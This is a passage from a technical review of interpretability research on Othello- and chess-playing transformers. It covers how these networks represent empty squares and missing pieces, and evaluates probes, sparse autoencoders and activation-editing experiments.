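Attention heads can also respond to a missing move. A head's attention weights always add up to 1, so a head that attends to a certain move has to attend to something else when that move has not occurred. In Wong's model, a head in the third layer attends to the D5 move if there is one and otherwise tends to attend to the first step of the game. When it attends to the first step, it writes a vector for "D5 is empty" into the residual stream. This is closer to an active sign of absence than anything in the first layer of Othello-GPT. The head's contribution is unclear,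 though, because a probe two layers earlier can already detect whether D5 is empty.

### How empty squares become legal moves

The network mostly uses emptiness later, when it predicts moves. A clear example is a neuron in the sixth layer of Wong's model, similar to the one Nanda describes in Othello-GPT. Its input weights align with three facts about the board: F2 is empty, F3 holds an opponent's disc and F4 holds one of the player's own. Its output weights raise the score for F2, which is a legal move when all three are true.

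A simplified version of the neuron would compute

- z = ReLU(t + m − p − 1)

where t is 1 if the opponent owns F3, m is 1 if the player owns F4, and p is 1 if F2 is filled. With the right discs in place and F2 empty, z is 1 + 1 − 0 − 1 = 1. Filling F2 lowers it to 0, and so does taking away either of the other discs. Like neuron 377, this neuron would encode the absence of a disc, yet its only information about F2 could be a "played" signal with a negative weight. The network can therefore act on an empty square without any earlier signal dedicated to emptiness.

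Singh and colleagues searched for such rules automatically. For each neuron in Othello-GPT, they trained a decision tree to predict the neuron's activation from up to four successive yes/no questions about the board. The questions could concern the state of any square, the latest move or the discs it had flipped. In the sixth layer, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of 2,048 neurons. The answers along each path to high activation form a rule, such as "C0 is blank, D1 is theirs and E2 is mine".

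Singh and colleagues do not report how often these rules require an empty square. Most rules for legal moves probably do, because a move is legal only if its target square is empty, but a tree can leave this condition out if the other conditions already make an empty square likely. The rules also cannot show how a neuron detects emptiness. A neuron that responds to "neither mine nor theirs" would match the same boards as one that responds to "empty", and Singh and colleagues simplify the rules by logic, for instance replacing "not theirs and not empty" with "mine".

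To test whether the rules affect the network's output, the researchers chose two patterns for each square that each make it a legal move, such as a diagonal line and a row. They switched off the neurons that respond to one pattern, then compared positions with only that pattern to positions with only the other. On the 48 squares outside the central four-by-four area, the score (logit) for the legal move fell by 1.85 in the first group and by 0.68 in the second. The move's probability dropped below a tenth of its original value in 34% of cases in the first group and 8% in the second.

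These neurons clearly help predict particular legal moves, but other parts of the network must contribute too, because in most positions the move kept more than a tenth of its probability. The experiment provides less evidence about emptiness. Both patterns lead to the same target square, which is empty in both groups, so the difference between the groups reflects the lines of discs. Isolating the effect of the empty square would require positions with the same line but an occupied target square.

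Emptiness may matter even more late in the game. Nanda and colleagues found that from around move 30, the network often represents the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the full board. They suggest it might combine emptiness with simpler facts, such as whether a square lies on the border or has the player's own discs around it. This could work because few empty squares remain and each is increasingly likely to be a legal move. The researchers did not identify the neurons or attention heads behind such a shortcut, so it is still a hypothesis.

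### Empty as one of three values

A standard linear probe learns separate directions for every square, 192 in all. It cannot show whether "A4 is empty" and "B4 is empty" have anything in common. Lee and colleagues built a probe that separates the square from its state. It learns one vector r for each square and one vector f for each of the three states, which all squares share. It then represents a whole board as a sum of products:

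- B = Σ r(s) · f(state of s)ᵀ

Each product is a small matrix that represents a square together with its state. To find the state of a square s, the probe computes the score r(s)ᵀ · B · f for each of the three states and picks the state with the highest score.

For example, on a board with only two squares, let r(A4) = (1, 0) and r(B4) = (0, 1), and let the states be empty = (1, 0), mine = (−1, 1) and yours = (−1, −1). If A4 is mine and B4 is empty, B has the rows (−1, 1) and (1, 0). Reading B4 gives the second row, which scores 1 for "empty" and −1 for both "mine" and "yours". Reading A4 gives the first row, which scores 2 for "mine", 0 for "yours" and −1 for "empty".

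The real probe uses 52 numbers per square and 2 per state, and it reaches 99% accuracy with 56,582 weights, compared with 98,304 for the standard probe. When Lee and colleagues used a general method to compress the standard probe to a similar size, its accuracy was only 85%. The real probe's accuracy at this size therefore seems to depend on representing squares and states separately. In the learned state vectors, the main axis separates empty squares from filled ones and the other axis separates the two players' discs, much as in the example. Changing a square's state in this representation, including to empty, changes the predicted moves as expected.

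Like the standard probe, this one does not show whether "empty" is a signal or the lack of one. Subtracting (1, 0) from all three state vectors in the example gives (0, 0) for empty, (−2, 1) for mine and (−2, −1) for yours. An empty square then adds nothing to B, although the matrix contains the same information. The angles between the state vectors do not show this either. When Cao and colleagues trained this type of probe several times, one such angle varied between about 105° and 131° with no change in accuracy.

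Lee and colleagues do not claim that Othello-GPT itself stores the board in this form, but their result suggests that emptiness has a common structure across squares, which 60 unrelated "played" signals would not necessarily have.

### Why a chess network needs another method

The circuit in the first layer works because a move in Othello permanently fills one square. In chess, every move also empties a square. In the example game, the moves up to Black's capture on h6 name six different squares: e4, e5, f3, c6, d4 and h6. A network that started with the usual 32 filled squares and marked every named square as filled would count 38, but only 30 are filled. The other eight (e2, e7, g1, b8, d2, h7, c1 and g7) have lost the pieces that started there, and none of them appears in the notation.

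Notation that also named the square a piece leaves would help, but counting arrivals and departures would still not be enough. In this game, three pieces arrive on h6 (a black pawn, White's bishop and the g-pawn) and none moves away, but only one is there at the end. The network has to use what was already on the square to detect that the second and third arrivals are captures.

Once a chess network has worked out which bishop moved, it must also cancel its earlier record of a piece on c1. Othello-GPT never has to cancel a "played" signal, because a square in Othello stays occupied once a piece is placed there. The way it finds empty squares is therefore good evidence about how a transformer handles a permanent change, but weak evidence about how one would register that a piece has left a square.

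## Which absences unsupervised methods find

A probe has a class for "empty" because a researcher defined one. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained without labels, so any feature for an empty square in its dictionary would not come from a researcher's choice of classes. But SAE training has its own biases, and these affect which absences it finds.

### What the sparsity penalty favours

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, trained more than 500 SAEs each on Chess-GPT and Othello-GPT. In its standard form, an SAE turns an activation vector x into feature activations f, and these into a reconstruction x̂:

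- f = ReLU(W_e(x − b) + c)
- x̂ = W_d f + b

Here b and c are constant vectors, and each column of W_d is the direction of one feature, with length 1. Training minimises the average of

- ‖x − x̂‖ + λ · (f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes each active feature in proportion to its activation, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

A dictionary with one feature for each possible content of each square, including "empty", would have 64 active features in every chess position. At least 32 of them would be for empty squares, and in an ending with twelve pieces, 52 would be.

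The SAE can avoid most of this cost. Suppose the activation vector is a sum of one vector per square, v(s, content of s). Then

- x = Σ v(s, empty) + Σ [v(s, piece on s) − v(s, empty)]

where the first sum runs over all 64 squares and the second only over the occupied ones. The first sum is the same in every position, so the constant b can supply it without any penalty. The SAE then needs one active feature per piece, which makes 30 in the example game after Black's capture on h6 and 12 in the ending. It reconstructs the activations perfectly without a single feature for an empty square, even if the network represents emptiness with a strong signal of its own.

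The penalty doesn't always work against absences, though. Suppose the network represents one square with a single number, which is 1 when the square is filled and −1 when it is empty. If the square is filled in a fraction p of all positions, there are three ways to reconstruct the number:

| Features for this square | Constant in b | Average activation | If p = 0.2 | If p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
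| One for "filled" | −1 | 2p | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| One for "empty" | 1 | 2(1 − p) | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| One for each | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The dictionary with the lowest sparsity penalty has a feature for whichever state is rarer. Most chess squares are empty most of the time, so an SAE should mostly learn features for pieces. But a white pawn often stays on f2 for much of the game, so a feature for "no pawn on f2" could incur a lower penalty than one for the pawn.

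The network contains the same single number in all three rows, so a feature for "empty" doesn't prove that the network has a separate signal for emptiness, and neither does a successful probe.

### One signal, two features

SAE activations cannot be negative, so the last row of the table needs two features. *AbsTopK* (2025) points out that this constraint either splits a two-sided concept into two features or loses one of its sides. The split seems to be common in language models. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) reports that most features active on more than 30% of inputs are paired with one pointing in almost exactly the opposite direction. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) notes that these pairs disappear when the SAE can use negative activations. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proposes another design that lets one feature carry both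 positive and negative evidence.

Testing Othello-GPT with an SAE that allows negative feature values would be useful. An ordinary SAE might have one feature for "A4 is filled" and another for "A4 is empty". If the two merged into one feature in the new SAE, they were probably the positive and negative sides of one signal.

The constraint also hides suppression. Suppose the feature for a white bishop on c1 has a value of 2 before the ReLU when the bishop is there, −0.1 when the square is empty and −3 when a knight stands on it. The SAE outputs 2, 0 and 0, so its output does not show that the knight strongly suppresses the feature. Researchers can see the suppression by reading the values before the ReLU, as Hesse and colleagues recommend for neurons.

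### Nine features for empty squares in Othello

An early experiment, published in 2024, tested whether an SAE would find the Othello board state without labels. The researcher trained a new copy of Othello-GPT, then trained an SAE with 1,024 features on its layer 6 activations. A feature counted as an accurate classifier if its AUROC was above 0.9 for one state of one square. For "A4 is empty", the AUROC is the probability that the feature is more active in a random position where A4 is empty than in a random position where it isn't.

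There are 192 combinations of a square and a state. Linear probes passed the threshold for 180 of them, all except the twelve for the four central squares. The SAE had accurate features for only nine, all for whether a square is empty. Its best feature for anything else identified the state of a corner, with an AUROC of 0.86. For discs elsewhere on the board, the best AUROC was 0.83.

The researcher's explanation is that detecting an empty square only requires checking for its token, as Othello-GPT's first layer does, whereas determining who owns a disc also requires tracking flips. Corners are an exception because no one can flip a disc there, so it always belongs to the player who placed it.

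The count of nine depends heavily on the setup. The total rose to 33 of 180 after other researchers suggested using earlier layers and separate weights for the encoder and decoder. Layers 2 and 3 worked best. Ten training runs with different random seeds gave somewhat different features, but most of the accurate classifiers were for squares around the centre and for corners. In these runs, only corners had features that accurately indicated whose disc was on the square.

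The network was also weak: it was trained on 640,000 games, compared with 20 million for the original Othello-GPT, and about 5% of its predicted moves were illegal, compared with 0.01%. Probes on it misclassified 10% of squares. But the weak network is probably not the main reason for the low count, because another group trained SAEs on the original network at the same layer and reported very similar results. The SAE itself may have been undertrained, as one commenter argued from its reconstruction errors.

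Finding nine features for empty squares and none for discs does not necessarily contradict the argument that SAEs leave emptiness out, because the sparsity penalty in this experiment was mild. On average, about 122 features were active at once, more than enough for each of the 64 squares to have one.

The positions of the features fit the sparsity penalty explanation quite well. Players usually fill the squares around the centre early, so "empty" is the rarer state there and a feature for it incurs a smaller penalty. Corners tend to fill late, so discs are rarer there. Features for squares in the ring between the centre and the edge should incur the largest penalty, because those squares are empty in closer to half of positions. In the layer 3 run, the SAE had up to 30 accurate classifiers, and only one was for a square in that ring. Ease of computation alone would not predict this gap, because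 checking for a token is equally easy for all 60 squares. No one has tested the penalty explanation directly, for example by training SAEs only on late positions, where it predicts more features for empty squares.

A simpler explanation is that some of the nine features track the stage of the game. If a square next to the centre is empty, the game has probably just begun, so a feature that is active in the opening would score well for "empty" on that square. Comparing positions with the same move number would rule this out.

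Several features seemed to detect legal moves, but their activations showed that they responded to empty squares, many of which happened to be legal moves.

### Scores that leave out the empty squares

Karvonen and colleagues wanted an objective way to compare SAEs, and they used board games because the facts a good SAE should capture can be listed. They trained SAEs with 4,096 and 8,192 features on activations after the sixth layer.

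The first is coverage. A feature counts as "on" when its activation exceeds a fraction t of its maximum. For every property g in a set G, such as "there is a white knight on f3", the researchers find the feature that best predicts it and average the scores:

- coverage = (1/|G|) · Σ_g max_i F1(feature i, g)

They try several values of t and keep the best result. A coverage of 1 means that every property has its own perfect feature.

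The second measure is board reconstruction. Using 1,000 games, the researchers list for each feature the properties that hold at least 95% of the time when the feature is on. In 1,000 other games, they predict a property whenever any feature listed for it is on, then compute the F1 score of the whole predicted board. Features for combinations of pieces can raise this score. For example, a feature that is on for "white pawn on e4 and white knight on f3" helps to reconstruct both squares, but it adds little to coverage because it misses most positions with only one of the two pieces.

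| Score | SAE on an untrained network | Best SAE on the trained network | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The SAEs recover much of the board, though less than the probes do, but the scores cover only pieces that are present. Each of the 768 chess properties is one of twelve piece types on one of 64 squares, and none is "empty". The researchers also leave empty squares out of the reconstruction score, according to a footnote.

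They also leave out pieces on their starting squares, for a good reason that *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* highlights. An SAE on the first layer, where probes find little information about the board, scored 0.52 on reconstruction when these pieces counted and 0.01 when they didn't. Early in a game most pieces haven't moved, so a feature that tracks the position in the text can reconstruct most of the board. The same shortcut would work for empty squares in the middle of the board, most of which start empty and stay empty for a while. A fair score for emptiness would have to focus on squares that a piece has left.

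In the example game after Black's capture on h6, the board has 30 pieces. Of these, 24 are on their starting squares, so only the six on e4, d4, f3, e5, c6 and h6 count towards the score. The other 58 squares, including c1, don't. Three imaginary dictionaries with perfectly accurate features would score as follows:

| Dictionary | Active features | Reconstruction score |
|---|---|---|
| One feature per piece | 30 | 1 |
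| One feature per piece and one per empty square | 64 | 1 |
| One feature per empty square | 34 | 0 |

The second dictionary's 34 additional features don't raise its scores, and it looks worse than the first on sparsity, which researchers usually report alongside the scores. The third identifies every empty square but scores zero. If the cost argument is right, features such as "no pawn on f2" are among the absences an SAE is most likely to learn, and these scores would miss them too.

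A separate set of properties is more closely related to missing pieces, such as whether the player to move still has a queen. The best SAE feature for this property reaches an F1 of 0.96, but the best feature from an untrained network reaches 0.93. Players have their queens in most positions, so a feature that predicts "yes" nearly every time gets a high score. Karvonen and colleagues don't report the F1 for predicting that the queen is gone, which would be more informative.

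Later work has kept these choices. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025) uses the same 768 chess properties to evaluate a different kind of network. Cao and colleagues compared eight types of SAE on Othello-GPT, each with roughly 200 features active at once, more than enough for one per square. But they used the evaluation code from the 2024 study. They point out that this code lists three states for each Othello square and then masks "blank", so only 128 of the 192 properties can score, yet the code divides by 192, which limits coverage to 0.667. If the 2024 figure of 0.52 was calculated with the same divisor, average coverage of the disc properties was about 0.78. Adding the blank properties back would require little new code.

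### When a feature follows the notation

A feature can predict a fact about the board perfectly and still depend on the game's notation. Kutasov and Steinberg studied 30 features from one of the Chess-GPT SAEs that perfectly classified whether the player to move is in check. Chess notation marks a check with a "+" after the move. The sign is redundant because the position already shows whether the king is under attack. Chess-GPT can evidently work this out, since it predicted the "+" about 97% of the time when the researchers cut the text off just before it.

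When the "+" was removed from games in which White was in check, the 30 features almost never became active, and the share of the model's moves that were legal fell from about 100% to 60%. In almost 40% of cases, the model ignored the check.

The features respond mostly to the "+", but they do affect the model's moves. When the researchers raised all 30 to 30% of their maximum in positions without a check, the score of the letter K, for a king move, rose from about zero to the highest of any character.

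In Chess-GPT's training games, a "+" follows every check that isn't checkmate, so a missing "+" is strong evidence that there is no check. Chess-GPT appears to use this absence, which is in the text rather than on the board. A feature for a missing bishop could also rely on notation. In "4.Bxh6 gxh6", the second "x" shows that Black has captured something on h6, so a feature that responds to this pattern would often be right about the bishop without representing c1. Researchers could test this by leaving out the "x", or by comparing games in which the same notation describes captures of different pieces.

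The model's moves remained legal 60% of the time. A model with no information about the check would do worse, since most moves do not get a king out of check. Some of that information must therefore reach the output without the 30 features, possibly through other features or through the part of the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct. For the same reason, if a dictionary has no feature for an absence, that is weak evidence that the network lacks the information.

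About half of the SAE's features are tied to one part of the notation, such as the character after a full stop or after an "x". A feature for an empty square might be active only when the model predicts a move's destination. Karvonen and colleagues read the activations only at the full stop before White's move, so they would miss such a feature.

### Dictionaries that do contain absences

Newer work on chess engines studies networks that receive the board as input and keep a separate vector for each of the 64 squares. A single feature for "this square is empty" can serve the whole board and adds only one active feature per empty square, so the sparsity argument against features for emptiness is much weaker for these networks.

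*Chessformer* (2026) includes one clear example. It uses a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that reproduces what an MLP computes instead of reconstructing its input. The researchers trained it on two layers of a network that predicts human moves. They described the first 20 features in each layer, which they regard as an approximately unbiased sample because the order of features is arbitrary. One of these features is active on a vacant square next to a rook in the corner, such as b1 or g1 after White's knight has left. The researchers based this description on the positions that activate the feature most, and didn't test whether putting a piece on the square turns it off. The feature also responds to something more specific than an empty square, since it needs the rook.

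In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) applied transcoders to every MLP of a recent Leela network, with 16,384 features per layer and 30 active on each square. They wrote explicit rules for some of the features and checked the rules against positions. In the first layer, one feature marks the opponent's knights and another the player's own pawns, both with 100% precision and recall. The published list has no feature for an empty square, but it includes only a selection of the features. Some of those listed concern squares that a knight or bishop can reach, many of which will be empty. The rules test only whether the piece can reach the square, so they do not show how the features respond when another piece already stands there.

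The most direct evidence comes from *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Zhang, 2026), which trained a 6-layer transformer on a six-by-six board, along with an SAE and a transcoder for each layer. Zhang described the features by fitting small decision trees that predict when each one is active from about 700 yes/no facts about the game. Several of the resulting rules mention only absences. The rule for one SAE feature in the third layer is "the sequence does not contain square 16", with an F1 of 1.0. In an example game, the feature stayed active for 26 steps and switched off when a player took the square. Other features follow the same pattern for squares 8 and 27, and one in the second layer is active while squares 16 and 17 are both unplayed.

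Switching off the feature for square 16 lowered the predicted probability of that move by more than 90% at all 14 steps where it was legal. A transcoder feature in the first layer plays the same role for square 19. When Zhang switched it off at a single step, the probability of playing there fell from 40.5% to 21.4%. Switching it off at every step lowered the probability at that same step to 8.5%, which suggests that later steps also use what the network computed earlier. All of these interventions come from one game, so they show that such features can affect the network's predictions but not how often they do.

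The training method may explain why these dictionaries contain so many features that are active for most of a game. Zhang trained them to preserve the network's next-move predictions, without a separate reconstruction error, and found that the strength of the sparsity penalty had almost no effect. An unplayed square may be a legal next move, so a feature for it is useful even if it is often active. An average of about 16 squares are unplayed during a 32-move game, and the third-layer SAE has about 37 active features, which could include one for each unplayed square.

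Even these results do not establish that the network has a separate signal for emptiness. The SAE's encoder includes a constant and a ReLU, so it can turn the lack of a "played" signal into an active feature, as the MLP neurons in Othello-GPT can. The decoder then adds a vector for "unplayed" whenever the feature is active. Switching the feature off removes that vector, which could affect later layers in the same way as adding the "played" signal.

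Comparing directions would help distinguish the two cases. If the decoder's vector for "square 16 is unplayed" is the reverse of what the network writes when a player takes that square, the SAE has probably relabelled a presence signal. If a substantial part of the vector points in a different direction, researchers could remove only that part and see whether the move's probability still falls.

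## Making a model act as if a piece were gone or added

In board-editing experiments, researchers change a network's internal representation of the board but not the moves in the prompt. The representation then describes a different board from the one those moves produce, and the researchers test whether the model's next moves are legal on the edited board.

### Deleting a pawn, step by step

Karvonen ran such a test on Chess-GPT. In one position, the model's next move is White's pawn from c2 to c3, and the edit deletes this pawn:

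1. The linear probe for c2 has a vector of 512 numbers that detects "my pawn". Karvonen scales it to length 1, which gives the direction p.
2. The model reads the same game text again. At several layers, Karvonen applies the edit x′ = x + αp with a negative α, which subtracts the pawn's direction. In the 16-layer model, α is −2 and the edit covers every second layer from 5 to 13.
3. The model generates five new moves.
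4. Karvonen checks whether each move is legal on a board without the pawn.

The text still implies that a pawn stands on c2. A model unaffected by the edit would keep moving that pawn to c3, which is illegal on the counterfactual board. White also has a queen on d3, which can move to c2 only if the pawn is gone. That queen move would be better evidence than a lack of pawn moves, because the model would be treating c2 as empty.

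### Flipping, erasing and adding discs

Li and colleagues were the first to edit Othello-GPT's board, and they changed only the colour of discs. Their nonlinear probes offered no single direction to add, so they adjusted the activations by gradient descent:

- x′ = x − α · ∂L/∂x

L measures how far the probe's reading of x is from the counterfactual board. Each small step that moves x against the derivative of L brings the reading closer to that board.

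Editing one layer was not enough. In an example with a disc on C4, the next layer restored the original colour, presumably because the moves in the sequence still implied it. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the edit in five successive layers, and the later layers stopped reversing it.

Edits are scored by comparing the N legal moves on the counterfactual board with the model's N highest-scoring moves. The error is the number of illegal moves among the model's N plus the number of legal moves missing from them. Each illegal move takes the place of a legal one, so it adds 2 to the error. For example, if the board has five legal moves and the model's top five include only four of them, the error is 2.

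Nanda and colleagues used the same score to evaluate their simpler edit, which adds a probe direction at each layer. They also erased discs by adding the "empty" direction for each disc's square.

| Counterfactual board | Type of edit | Average errors without the edit | Average errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One disc flipped, board reachable by legal play | Gradient descent | 2.68 | 0.12 |
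| One disc flipped, board unreachable by legal play | Gradient descent | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| One disc flipped | Adding a direction | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| One disc erased | Gradient descent | 2.73 | 0.11 |
| One disc erased | Adding a direction | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| One disc changed after move 30 | Adding a direction | 1.99 | 0.11 |
| One of the latest flips undone | Subtracting a direction | 1.69 | 0.49 |

The unreachable boards matter because Othello-GPT cannot have met them in training. Its correct moves there can't come from memorised positions.

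Adding the empty direction left 0.02 errors per board, compared with 1.4 without the edit. No Othello game repeats a square, so the model could have learned never to predict a square already in its input. It would then fail whenever the counterfactual board allows a move onto the erased square. Nanda and colleagues do not report how often this happened, but the low error rate makes such a rule unlikely.

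Adding the empty direction may only cancel the first layer's record that someone played there, so the result does not show a separate signal for emptiness.

In the last row of the table, the edit removes an event, the flipping of a disc. Nanda and colleagues trained another probe to detect which discs the latest move had flipped. When they subtracted the probe's direction for one of those discs, the model mostly predicted moves as if that disc had kept its old colour, but it made more errors than with the other edits.

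The reverse test adds a disc to an empty square. In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, Baldwin trained a new copy of the model on 5 million games and edited it at a single layer. In the training games, a square outside the centre is always empty until a move is played there, so the added disc contradicts what the model has learned. Baldwin still reports near-ideal predictions. The evidence is weaker than for erasing, because Baldwin gives no average error for these edits.

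Baldwin also describes an edit that changed more than intended. Turning a white disc on A1 black should not have affected the legal moves in that position, but the edit also turned the disc on B2 black in the model's internal record. The model then gave a low probability to B4, which was a legal move on the intended board. That low probability was correct for the board that the probe now decoded from the model's activations.

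Baldwin suggests two explanations. The network may store the two squares along overlapping directions, or the probe may have learned to use B2 as a clue to A1, because the two squares are correlated in real games. In the second case, a better probe would give a direction that changes only A1. The same problem could affect an edit meant to delete a single piece, so researchers should also check the probe's readings for all the other squares.

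For larger changes, Baldwin replaced the whole board at once. The probe is a matrix W that turns the 512 activations into 192 scores, three for each square. Baldwin chose the scores s for the new board and calculated

- x′ = W⁺s

where W⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of W, the matrix that comes closest to reversing it. The result overwrites the residual stream completely at that step, including any information the probe does not read. In one example, the new board came from a different game, and the model still clearly separated its legal moves from the illegal ones.

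Baldwin ran about 28,000 of these replacements and measured how much probability the network gave to illegal moves. Replacements at layers 4 and 5 worked best. After earlier replacements, the network mostly returned to the true board, because attention still brought in the real moves. Later replacements destroyed what the network had already computed about its next move. So in the middle layers, the board that the probe reads is nearly all the network needs from the current step to predict legal moves.

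### Removing chess pieces

Karvonen tested the deletion on 5,000 chess positions, each time removing the piece that the model was about to move. Without the edit, 40.5% of the 16-layer model's moves were legal on the board with that piece removed, and most of the illegal moves were attempts to move the deleted piece. With the edit, 92.0% of its moves were legal. For the 8-layer model, the share rose from 41.0% to 90.4%.

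Much of this improvement could come from the model no longer moving the piece. Checking the same moves against the original board helps isolate a stronger effect. Only 85.4% of the edited 16-layer model's moves were legal on that board, compared with 99.9% before the edit. So between 6.6% (92.0 − 85.4) and 14.6% (100 − 85.4) of its moves were legal only with the piece gone. Such a move must land on the vacated square or pass through it, so the model does use the missing piece's square, although in a minority of its moves.

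In the c2 example, the edit removed the pawn from the probe's reading of the board but also made the other pawns less distinct, which may explain some of the remaining illegal moves. When Karvonen searched for the best edit strength separately for each move, about 98% of the moves were legal. That figure is an upper bound, because the search chose each strength by checking whether the resulting move was legal.

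Davis and colleagues repeated the test on a larger scale, with 498,058 interventions on their 12-layer chess transformer. In one position, which is close to the example game, the model's top move was bishop from c1 to h6. After they subtracted the direction for the bishop on c1, the top move became knight from g1 to f3.

The score is the total probability that the model assigns to legal continuations. Without an edit, the model scored 99.7% on the original board and 41.0% on the board with the piece removed. The linear edit raised the second score to an average of 88.8%.

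Davis and colleagues also tried directions derived from SAEs, in a further 403,848 interventions. They trained a probe on the SAE features and translated its weights back into the residual stream, and they compared average features with and without a given piece. Both methods left about 41% of the probability on legal moves, which is no better than with no edit. They attribute this to the lack of labels, which lets SAE training combine unrelated facts in one feature. Their SAEs may also have been too sparse, with about 14 active features on average, fewer than the pieces on most boards.

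The 88.8% score is weaker evidence about empty squares than Karvonen's figures are. This model writes a move as two tokens, one for the square a piece leaves and one for the square it reaches, and the score covers only the next token. When that token is the departure square, the model can score well by choosing a different piece, without having to move anything onto or through c1.

A case study by the same researchers tests an added piece too. After White's pawn goes to e4 and Black's to d5, the model gives 75.8% of the probability to capturing the pawn on d5. They then edit four squares at once:

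- u = pawn on d7 + pawn on e5 − pawn on d5 − pawn on e7

Adding u to the activations produces the board that would exist if Black had played e5 instead. White's e4 pawn is now blocked and has nothing to capture. The model assigns almost no probability to moving it and 76% to moving the pawn on d2. To predict this, the model must account for both the missing pawn on d5 and the new one on e5. This is a single example, but it tests the consequences of a changed board more thoroughly than the large experiment does.

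Adding the model's activations from six tokens later worked less well than adding the probe directions, leaving only 62% of the probability on moves that were legal on the later board. The probe directions worked worst for removing a black queen from a1, perhaps because a black pawn can promote there and the model handles promotions poorly.

### Where in the network the edits work

A probe can read the board well in layers where editing the model's representation of the board has little effect. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, tested such edits on their own 8-layer Othello model. They gave the model one of two legal moves from the same position, then edited its activations at one layer so that the probe read the board as it would be after the other move. They compared the model's scores for the next move with those it gives after actually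 receiving the other move. Over 50 games, edits in the middle layers brought the two sets of scores closer together. Edits in the last two layers had no visible effect, although probes there were 99.5% accurate.

The other studies found a similar mismatch:

| Model | Layers | Where the probe reads best | Where edits work best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baldwin's Othello model | 8 | Layer 6 | Layers 4 and 5, for whole boards |
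| Hazineh and colleagues' Othello model | 8 | Layers 6 to 8 | Middle layers |
| Karvonen's smaller Chess-GPT | 8 | Layer 6 | Layer 5, for edits at one layer |
| Davis and colleagues' chess model | 12 | Layers 7 and 8 | Layers 3 to 7 |

In the smaller Chess-GPT, 85.5% of moves were legal after an edit to layer 5 alone, compared with 42.5% after an edit to layer 8 and 7.7% after an edit to layer 1. The layer 8 result is about the same as with no edit. The layer 1 edit seems to have damaged the model, since far fewer moves were legal than without it.

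Davis and colleagues attribute the pattern to the order of the computation. In the first layers, the network has not yet worked out the board, so it can overwrite the edit later. By the last layers, it has already used the board to choose a move, so changing the record comes too late to affect that choice, even though the record is still readable.

Hazineh and colleagues also found weaker effects late in the game and suggested that the model may then rely on surface statistics. Nanda and colleagues' edits nevertheless reduced errors from 1.99 to 0.11 after move 30. The difference in method probably explains this, because Nanda and colleagues edited several layers and found that an edit has to cover enough of them to change the predictions. The model still uses its representation of the board late in the game, but changing one layer may not be enough to override its other ways of finding a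 legal move.

Some networks do not use the board representation that a probe can read. Hazineh and colleagues trained a one-layer model that made legal moves about 95% of the time, and a linear probe could recover much of the board from it. Editing this representation did not change the model's moves as expected. Edits did change the moves of a model with four layers and a single attention head, much as they did in the 8-layer model.

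### Subtracting a pawn or adding "empty"

Subtracting a piece's direction can have a different effect from adding the empty direction, depending on which signals the network contains. The table compares two simple networks when a pawn is on c2. The first has only a pawn signal, and the second also has a signal for an empty square.

| Edit | Network with a pawn signal only | Network with both signals |
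|---|---|---|
| None | Pawn 1 | Pawn 1, empty 0 |
| Subtract "pawn" | Pawn 0, like any empty square | Pawn 0, empty 0, unlike any real square |
| Add "empty" | No such signal to raise | Pawn 1, empty 1, unlike any real square |
| Both | Pawn 0, like any empty square | Pawn 0, empty 1, like any empty square |

If the second network's later layers rely on the empty signal, subtracting the pawn alone should not make the network treat c2 as free. Other pieces should move there less often than they do after both changes. In the first network, the subtraction alone should have the full effect.

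Karvonen tried both subtracting the direction for the moved piece and adding the direction for a blank square. All the methods worked, and subtraction alone worked best. This result and the moves onto or through vacated squares are some evidence that Chess-GPT can treat a square as empty once the signal for its piece is removed. Subtraction alone is the closest any of these studies comes to switching off a piece detector without changing anything else.

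But the subtraction probably did more than remove the pawn signal. A pawn on c2 and an empty c2 never occur together, so a probe can detect the pawn partly through a low "empty" signal. In the second network, the probe's direction might be (1, −1), where the first number is for the pawn and the second for "empty". Subtracting this direction from (1, 0) gives (0, 1), the pattern of an ordinary empty square. The edit would then have added a signal for absence without the researcher knowing.

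Adding the "empty" direction is similarly ambiguous. If the probe's rows sum to zero, adding it is the same as subtracting the directions for all twelve piece types, eleven of which are not on the square. This less precise edit could disturb the model more, which may be why Karvonen got better results with subtraction alone.

A fair comparison would run both edits on the same positions, at strengths that lower the probe's pawn reading equally, and count the moves that pass through the vacated square. Moves that land on the square are weaker evidence, because a white piece can land there by capturing a black piece but can pass through only if the square is empty. If subtraction allowed as many moves through the square as both edits together, a separate signal for emptiness would be unnecessary. If adding "empty" allowed more, the network would probably have such a signal, but researchers would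 still have to find the neurons that carry it. Karvonen does not report separate results for the two edits, so this can't be determined from the published figures.

### Using a counterfactual board and keeping one

The edits show that these models can use a counterfactual board when a researcher supplies it, even if it conflicts with the moves in the prompt. After Black captures the bishop on h6, Chess-GPT could probably predict sensible moves for a board with the bishop back on c1 if someone wrote that board into its activations, but it may never represent that board in ordinary play.

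Some of the results are evidence against a stored alternative board. In Li and colleagues' example, the next layer turned the edited disc back to its original colour, and Baldwin's early replacements mostly reverted to the true board. The network apparently keeps recomputing the actual position from the moves and overwrites anything that conflicts with it. These experiments cannot rule out an alternative board elsewhere in the activations, because none of them tested for one.

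Baldwin found that Othello-GPT can work out part of a counterfactual board by itself if it is given a false premise. One edit, applied after the first layer, reversed the signal for which player moves next. Over the following layers, the network gradually rebuilt its representation of the board to suit the new player, with some mistakes. In that example, all but two of the moves it then rated highly were legal for the other player. The network did more than read off a board that a researcher had written in, but a researcher still supplied the premise.

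### The challenge from adversarial games

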